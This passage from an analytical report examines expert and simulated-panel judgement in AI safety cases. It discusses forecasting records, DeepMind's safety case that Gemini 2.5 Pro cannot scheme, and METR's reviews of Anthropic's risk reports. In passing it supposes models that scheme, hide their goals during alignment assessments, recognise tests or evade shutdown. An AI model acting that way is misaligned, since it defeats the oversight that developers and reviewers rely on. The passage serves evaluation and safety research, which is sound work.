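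Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, as an error in the ransomware study shows. One question was meant to ask for the average ransom among victims who paid, which was $550,000 without AI, but the wording was ambiguous and the briefing also included the fact that 30% of victims paid. Four of the five GPT-5.1 panellists and four of the five Claude Opus 4.1 panellists multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The human experts answered the question as intended. A risk model using these panellists' estimates and including the payment rate as a separate step would have counted that rate twice and made expected ransoms less than a third of what they should be.

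Discussion then made the Claude panel's estimates worse. The one panellist that had interpreted the question correctly cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after the discussion showed it was an outlier. The GPT-5.1 panellist in the same position kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others had included the probability of payment in the figure. Clearer wording fixed the problem for both panels, but Lorenz and Fritz knew to look for a problem because they had human answers for comparison. They found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, the text a model produces before it answers. A reviewer who had read only the Claude panel's written reasons would have missed it, because they did not mention the multiplication.

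A formula from statistics shows how little many similar panellists add. If n panellists make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many fully independent panellists:

```
n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)
```

Fifty copies of one model whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to 1.1 independent estimates. Nine people with a correlation of 0.3 would be equivalent to 2.6. Nobody has measured these correlations for estimates of harm from AI, because that would require the true answers. Human experts who read the same research share errors too, but the small effect of the assigned roles suggests that the correlation within a simulated panel is high. Using models from several companies should help, though it would not have caught the ransom error. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread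 in the first round and by the disagreement between different models, because the final spread within one panel is too narrow.

Reproducibility is most useful for finding out what an estimate depends on. A reviewer can change the wording, remove a piece of evidence or switch to another model and see whether the estimate changes, without having to reconvene a human panel. When Lorenz and Fritz gave the GPT-5.1 panel newer measurements of the ice sheets, its median estimates fell by 11% to 28%.

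The low cost also makes it easy to cheat. Repeating the pilot with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69, so a developer could try 100 versions of the prompt for about $170 and put the most reassuring answer in its safety case. A reviewer who reran that prompt would get roughly the same result. Reviewers should therefore write their own versions of the questions and choose the models themselves. They can then ask the few available human experts the questions on which the models disagree most, such as how many criminal groups would join in.

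## How expert predictions about AI have turned out

By late 2026, enough expert predictions about AI could be checked to make scoring them worthwhile, though some questions, such as how many criminal groups a better AI model draws into ransomware, won't be answered soon. Some predictions were about when AI would reach a given ability, such as matching virologists on a test. Others were about how much difference such abilities would make in practice, and a few were about the chance of a catastrophe.

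Many of these studies compare experts with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in tournaments for forecasting near-term world events. Most superforecasters are not specialists in the subjects they forecast.

### When AI would reach an ability

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. AI had done much better than either group expected. In July 2025, it reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three others about benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average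 probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

The same people were far too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 600,000, but the real figure was 10,000. So the forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. The group's median forecast was much better than the typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat that rule.

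In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests the ability to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Most said after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

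*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Several of the forecasts come from a monthly survey that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues set up with 339 experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

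| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, more optimistic than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd, well above the average forecast: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert needs | Most panellists: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
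| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | 2026 |

The last forecasting error was the largest. Murphy and colleagues' panel was less pessimistic than the researchers in the table and gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

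Some forecasts have been good. Epoch AI compared predictions for 2025 with the scores at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles behind the ransomware model, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited a survey of 352 AI researchers about six years after they answered it, and judged their dates for 32 milestones "just right" overall. Experts mostly underestimated AI's abilities between 2022 and 2026, but not always.

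Todd offers two explanations. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, so Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought in terms of adding percentage points, but scores were multiplying. If a score has just gone from 2% to 4%, adding two percentage points at each step gives 10% after three more steps, while doubling gives 32%.

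Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests that the usual method of good forecasters may be at fault. They start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust a little for the present, which works for elections and wars but may work badly for AI. Some specialists reply that the errors need no explanation beyond chance. AI abilities tend to rise together, so dozens of missed benchmarks could be a single piece of bad luck, and forecasts for the next few years might err in the other direction. Even if they are right, relying on a panel remains risky because averaging does not remove an error that all the members share.

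Forecasters were also too sure of themselves. Carlini (2025) asked readers questions about AI in 2027 and had them give ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the right answer, whatever it turns out to be.

### How much difference the abilities made

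In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation of why the prediction failed. By 2026, regulators had approved around a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans, but cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans. Hinton had also assumed that all radiologists worked like one former student, who read scans all day and never spoke to patients.

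A laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 is a much better test, because forecasters made numerical predictions before they saw the result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Nobody taught them how to do the work or told them which materials to use.

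Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict these two figures:

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
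| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups could also be due to chance.

Forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but whether they overestimated the help from AI is less clear. Their overall median forecasts imply that AI would roughly double the success rate, and the trial had only nine successes, too few to rule that out. The 95% range for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the range for that estimate also includes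 no effect.

A forecaster who reasoned from benchmark scores could easily have overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. In the laboratory, however, the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source.

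Forecasts of AI revenue were too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd puts it at $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Errors about AI's effects have run in both directions, since people underestimated its revenue but overestimated how quickly it would replace radiologists and help novices with laboratory work.

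### The chance of a catastrophe

Experts in the biology study also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. In a separate scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

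The earlier panel put the risk at 1.5% if an AI matched the virologists, which o3 had already done. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters later in 2025, the median for a similar disaster in 2028 was 0.3%, even though their definition was slightly broader. The two panels had different members, which may explain the difference. People may also exaggerate the importance of an event when a question draws attention to it, or care less about a test once a model has passed it without visible harm. A developer should therefore ask a panel again after a condition comes true, instead of relying on the old conditional answer.

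Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel again after the laboratory trial. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together after they had seen the trial result and each other's forecasts. The result is a good reason to converge, but other people's forecasts are a weaker one, for the reasons given in the discussion of the Delphi method.

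Disagreement about whether AI threatens humanity is far greater. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the results of the tournament, which involved four months of forecasting and debate. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments.

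The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Again, neither side changed its estimate much. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and evading shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

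The debates were still useful because they showed that the two sides would mostly go on disagreeing even if they agreed about the next few years, which makes it hard for events to resolve the disagreement. Suppose the concerned group's 20% is spread evenly over 75 years, or about 0.3% a year. That group would put the probability of five years without a catastrophe at 98.5%, and the sceptics would put it at 99.99%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence for either side, and even weaker evidence if the danger comes mostly later, as many concerned experts believe.

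Being right about other questions does not show that someone is right about long-term risk. On the tournament's AI questions, the experts, who were also the more worried group, did better than the superforecasters. But when the institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 scored questions with their estimates of long-term risk, the correlations were all close to zero. This is an imperfect test, because most of those questions were not about AI. Someone can also be right that AI will advance quickly and wrong about how much harm will follow. In biology, forecasters expected AI to do well on the test later than it did, and they overestimated what novices would achieve in the laboratory. A catastrophe needs further steps, such as people who want to cause one and defences that fail, and neither result tested anyone's judgement of those.

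The result of a safety case can therefore depend on who is on the panel. If a regulator tolerated a risk of 1%, a developer could meet the limit by inviting sceptics, even if more concerned experts would have put the risk above 1%. A single median from a mixed panel would hide the difference between the groups, so a developer should report each group's estimate separately and explain why it chose those panel members.

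### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become very good at ordinary forecasting. No AI system had won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, until September 2026, when AI systems took first, second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

A separate Metaculus series compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question that summer, a difference that could easily be chance. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

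The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, with the caveat that its superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a fundamental flaw. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that AI models have not matched its forecasters in client work, though the sample is small. It also points out that the Metaculus professionals had been winning by a large margin, which was true until mid-2025 but not in either of the 2026 rounds.

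These results make simulated panels more credible for questions with a date and a clear answer. A safety case usually needs answers to conditional questions, such as how much the risk would rise if the company released a certain model. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers are now trying to measure how well AI systems judge cause and effect, using a computer strategy game that can be replayed with one decision changed.

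AI forecasters have made the same mistake about AI as human forecasters. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Telling a model to assume fast progress does not help much, because the model raises all its estimates about AI without working out what fast progress would lead to. A developer who replaced a human panel with AI forecasters could get an answer sooner, but would probably not avoid the error that has mattered most.

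### How long a claim of inability lasts

Many safety cases rest on the claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. Developers use forecasts to judge how long that claim will hold, and so when to test again or have stronger safeguards ready. A company that had planned around the median forecast for the virology test would have expected to have more than five years to prepare, but would have had only a few months.

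The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a recent survey of expert forecasts. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI model could complete software tasks of an hour and a half with 80% success. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. The first forecast implies doubling about every seven months, and at that pace AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless progress slows sharply after 2026, and the first gives no reason to expect a slowdown.

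On 8 May, before the survey closed, evaluators measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. At the same pace, that figure would reach eight hours in early 2027. If a developer's safety case depended on AI being unable to do a full day's work without help, its apparent period of safety would have shrunk from more than three years to less than one in under three weeks.

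A reviewer doesn't need to be an AI expert to do this kind of arithmetic. If a forecast implies slower progress than the recent trend, the developer should have to explain why. Planning around the early end of the range is also safer than planning around the median. If half of a panel expects a model to be dangerous before 2028, a safety case that is valid until 2028 has an even chance of failing before it expires, and the record so far suggests a higher chance. The best option is to tie the next test to what models can do. A developer could promise to test again whenever a new model's score rises halfway to the danger threshold, whatever the date.

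The laboratory trial suggests another way to make such a claim last longer. Models matched virologists on the test in April 2025, but novices with AI still mostly failed in the laboratory that summer, so a developer who could no longer claim that a model lacked the knowledge might still have claimed that novices could not make much use of it. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expect this to change slowly, with 7% of novices succeeding with AI in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Few developers should want to rely on those figures, because the forecasters had just learned that their first guesses were too high and may have overcorrected. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, so the evidence was already several months old when a developer could first cite it.

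## Expert judgement in published AI safety cases and their reviews

The safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft depended on a belief that its assessors took for granted, so unlike a forecaster who gives a number, they did not risk being proved wrong.

### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the danger had been present in the design for decades, and that the best chance to find it was the safety case that BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence prepared between 2001 and 2005.

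According to Haddon-Cave, they missed it because almost everyone involved assumed an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading the reports.

Thirty years of flying is evidence that such fires were rare, but the early years showed little about this danger because engineers added in-flight refuelling partway through that period. People preparing a safety case are also supposed to find dangers that a good record can hide, but here they treated the record as a reason not to look for them.

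The Nimrod example suggests four questions about any judgement in a safety case: whether the people who made it were independent, whether they saw the relevant evidence, whether they recorded their reasons, and whether anything short of a disaster could have shown the judgement to be wrong. Good answers on paper are not enough, since QinetiQ was nominally independent and could have read the reports.

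### DeepMind's case that its model could not scheme

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Showing that a model has no such goals is very hard, so DeepMind argued that this one lacked the ability to do severe harm by scheming:

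1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and what situation it is in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or the other.
3. It therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The first step is a judgement about what any AI system would need, so no test of Gemini could settle it. The second step is based on tests of the model.

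*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, some of them new to safety cases, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns, so that no one's first impression influenced the others. They also worked out for themselves how the kind of model it covers could cause harm. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step, and then criticised each other's work.

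The reviewers found much less support for the first step than its labels suggested. DeepMind labelled the evidence that situational awareness is necessary "expert consensus" and cited two works. The reviewers concluded that these works show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that a basic level is the right minimum. Two citations are also a poor record of a consensus, because a reader cannot tell which experts were asked or how many disagreed.

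The requirement for stealth depends on another premise, that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph arguing that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. The intuition is reasonable, but nobody had tested it against cases.

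The reviewers did so and found two incidents that seem to contradict it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Nobody had tried to hide the fault in either case. A model might be able to cause similar damage deliberately with only one bad change that looked like an ordinary mistake.

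Whether these examples refute the premise depends on the meaning of "severe", which DeepMind's safety case does not define. The reviewers set their own threshold, which a single incident could meet by causing more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss falls below it. In a separate paper, DeepMind described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and the CrowdStrike outage arguably falls below that. The examples show that one bad change can easily pass ordinary checks, but a much larger disaster might still require the sustained secrecy that DeepMind had in mind.

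In the second step, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind had not shown, for example, that the model was performing as well as it could. The reviewers used verbal grades instead of numbers because numbers would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped.

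They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make any decision. The case covers "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who maintain Android and Search. DeepMind also did not explain what would make the case stop being valid, although developers are trying to improve some of the abilities it depends on, such as situational awareness, which makes a product more useful.

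DeepMind recorded the reasons for its argument well. Outsiders could attack the weakest premise only because the company had written it down and published it, which most developers do not do. The reviewers were independent, but their only contact with DeepMind was a clarification of the main claim at the start and comments on a draft near the end. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter DeepMind's natural bias towards its own conclusion. This approach is good for finding faults but less reliable for judging how much each one matters, particularly since the reviewers applied the standards of a release decision to what may have been a research exercise.

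Their recommendations are based on what they lacked. Reviewers should get a definition of the harm, a description of the system and its surroundings, a period of validity, and the developer's own view of which parts are weakest. Reviewers should form an opinion on the dangers before reading the developer's, much as panellists in the IDEA protocol first answer privately. If some evidence has to stay secret, the developer should disclose that it exists, explain its role and show it to trusted reviewers.

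### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes its arguments about catastrophic risk in risk reports. The first, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), put the risk from misaligned actions by its models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions and let METR interview staff.

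In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, the argument about misalignment has eight main claims, most of them graded in words. The third is that the models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across the board in a way nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports it on four grounds:

| Ground | How unlikely it makes unnoticed severe misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
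| Experience with deliberately adversarial training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The particular training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Anthropic's assessment of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

Four weaker grades can together justify "very unlikely" if the grounds are independent. But if a model could hide its goals during the alignment assessment, other models in its family might have hidden theirs too, and the first and last grounds would then fail together. Judging how much the grounds overlap is therefore as important as judging each one, and words such as "somewhat" make that judgement hard to inspect.

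Another of the eight claims is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which is a judgement no experiment can settle. Anthropic lists several ways its argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude's approval would be weak evidence because its own safety is in question, but any specific fault it finds could be useful because people can check it.

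In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

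If the methods would give the same reassuring result for a dangerous model, they could not show the judgement to be wrong, and their result is hardly evidence of safety.

METR had reached similar verdicts before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It found several of the supporting claims weak, but relied partly on the weeks the model had been in public use without a major incident. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* rejected an earlier report's argument that AI taking over research and development posed very little risk. METR published the review in two versions because it expected Anthropic to revise the report, so outside criticism can evidently change such documents.

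METR has thus accepted conclusions about misalignment while finding the arguments for them inadequate. It published its reason, which is that the models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so others can watch for when that stops being true. This is an important difference from the Nimrod aircraft, which people also believed was safe whatever its safety case contained, partly because it had flown without trouble. But anyone who accepts the low rating for METR's reason is relying more on METR's judgement of the models' abilities than on Anthropic's case, and has little reason to expect the rating to hold for the next generation.

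### Asking staff whether a model could replace a colleague

Anthropic has also used its own employees as a panel. One threshold in its safety policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored so high on most of the automated tests that they could no longer show it was below the threshold. According to its system card, the technical report released with the model, the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that better tools and supporting software could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

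The sample is small but still provides some evidence. If one employee in six had believed that the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would have had only about a 5% chance of including none of them. The bigger problem is that colleagues who use the same tools and talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes. Under the formula given earlier for simulated panels, 16 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much evidence as three independent judges.

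The respondents were well placed to judge because they worked with the model and knew what junior researchers do, but they were not independent, since a "yes" could have brought costly new safeguards for their employer. The three-month limit was useful because it turned an opinion into a forecast that someone could score, provided that Anthropic had defined "replacement" in advance. A count of yes and no answers does not record people's reasons. Anthropic could improve such a survey with little extra effort by collecting anonymous probabilities and written reasons. Organisers who check whether people understood the question should go back to those who answered "no" as well as those who answered "yes", because otherwise the corrections will all go one way.

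In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz supported the model's release but thought the process behind it was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for the model's successor. The problem remained in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a summary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models.

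METR instead estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. It concluded that their abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate still depends partly on judgement, and its range is wide, but it starts from a series of measurements that will grow as later models are tested. METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so their expectations are less likely to have biased the result.

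### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

Developers have a strong argument for relying on their own staff. Insiders see training methods, unreleased models and incident records, some of which would help criminals or competitors if published. Outsiders without this information waste effort, as the DeepMind reviewers did when they had to work out what system the safety case covered. Haddon-Cave had good reason to distrust insiders, but still wanted safety cases written in-house by people who understood the equipment. The DeepMind reviewers also recommend that developers write their own safety cases.

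One objection to relying on insiders' judgement is that they have a stake in the answer. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in late 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that outside evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate, a condition that Anthropic employees who own its shares would not meet.

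A company's stake in the outcome can affect what it publishes even if its experts privately judge well. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a large factor, but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed more uncertainty. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also said that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but omitted the uncertainty, which readers needed to judge how close the company was to its own limits.

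Insiders can also miss problems, even though they know the system best. The security blog reports that Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons for the worse after disclosing a gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The company took eleven months to notice the gap. An outsider who asked for proof that the filters were running might have found it sooner.

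The two arguments are about different jobs. Insiders are best placed to write a safety case and supply its evidence, but that does not qualify them to decide whether it is good enough. Having other people decide works only if they can see most of what the insiders see.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

METR did not have such access for its October review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither. The conclusions did not change while Anthropic was commenting on the draft.

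Anthropic announced new terms that month. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

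| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR had asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on its access.

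METR had wide access for a review published in November, which began before the new arrangement and was separate from it. METR received unreleased benchmark scores, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic then redacted much of the accompanying report on the speed of its research, including the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR disclosed that the redactions included some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk.

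Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster, worsening the risk METR had warned about. This is plausible, but redactions can also protect a company's trade secrets, and readers cannot tell which motive decided any particular one. METR saw the evidence and recorded its reasons, but the public received its conclusion without all of those reasons, so trusting Anthropic's judgement now largely means trusting METR's.

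Some critics think METR cannot be relied on that heavily. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

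Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, and the loss of the veto answers part of the complaint. METR has also been willing to call a report inadequate, which suggests that its ties have not made it timid. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and Reuters cites experts who see the same practice at OpenAI as a threat to independence. So far, METR's reviews have criticised the reasoning but accepted that the risk was low. A better test of its independence will come if it ever concludes that a profitable model is too dangerous to release.

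### Whether the decision-maker understands

A good review achieves little if the executive who makes the decision does not understand it. A safety case used to be a sign that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that this no longer follows, because companies are in a hurry and an AI system can write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company has thought through. Even before such tools existed, the Nimrod aircraft's assessors produced a safety case without much understanding.

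Their proposal, from August 2026, has two parts. The first is a document that explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It must show that the argument is coherent and grounded in facts, and that its simplifications are accurate enough for the purpose. It must also explain any conflict with what outside sources report. For example, a model of human oversight might assume that reviewers never get tired. That simplification might be harmless when they check ten changes a day but seriously misleading when they check a thousand.

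The second part is a short personal statement in which the decision-maker claims to understand the matter well enough to decide. It covers the decision, why the question is framed as it is, the system in its setting, and the safety argument. For each, the decision-maker has to show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. For instance, an assessor might ask an executive to predict which claims would fail if the company's monitoring stopped working for a day. The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether it matters, and it can record a sense of unease that might lead to a new defeater. Decision-makers may defer to experts where they can justify doing so.

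The team tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They started from DeepMind's scheming case, but the exercise led them to withdraw the oversight premise they had taken from it. They also found that switching off a misbehaving agent does not stop code already running in customers' robots, a problem that a safety case for the model alone could easily miss.

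These results are useful, but they came from specialists playing decision-makers. The team has devised tests of understanding but has not yet given them to anyone. A real executive might pass by rehearsing the answers. If the company chose who set the test, the assessor would face the same question of independence as METR. The company would also have to settle beforehand who makes the decision if the executive fails.

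## Using proofs and judgement in one argument

An executive who understands a safety case still has to decide how much to believe it. Most AI safety cases depend on several claims all being true, and a proof might support one of them while expert judgement supports the rest. The proof removes only the doubts it covers, so small doubts about each claim can still add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

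### Assurance 2.0

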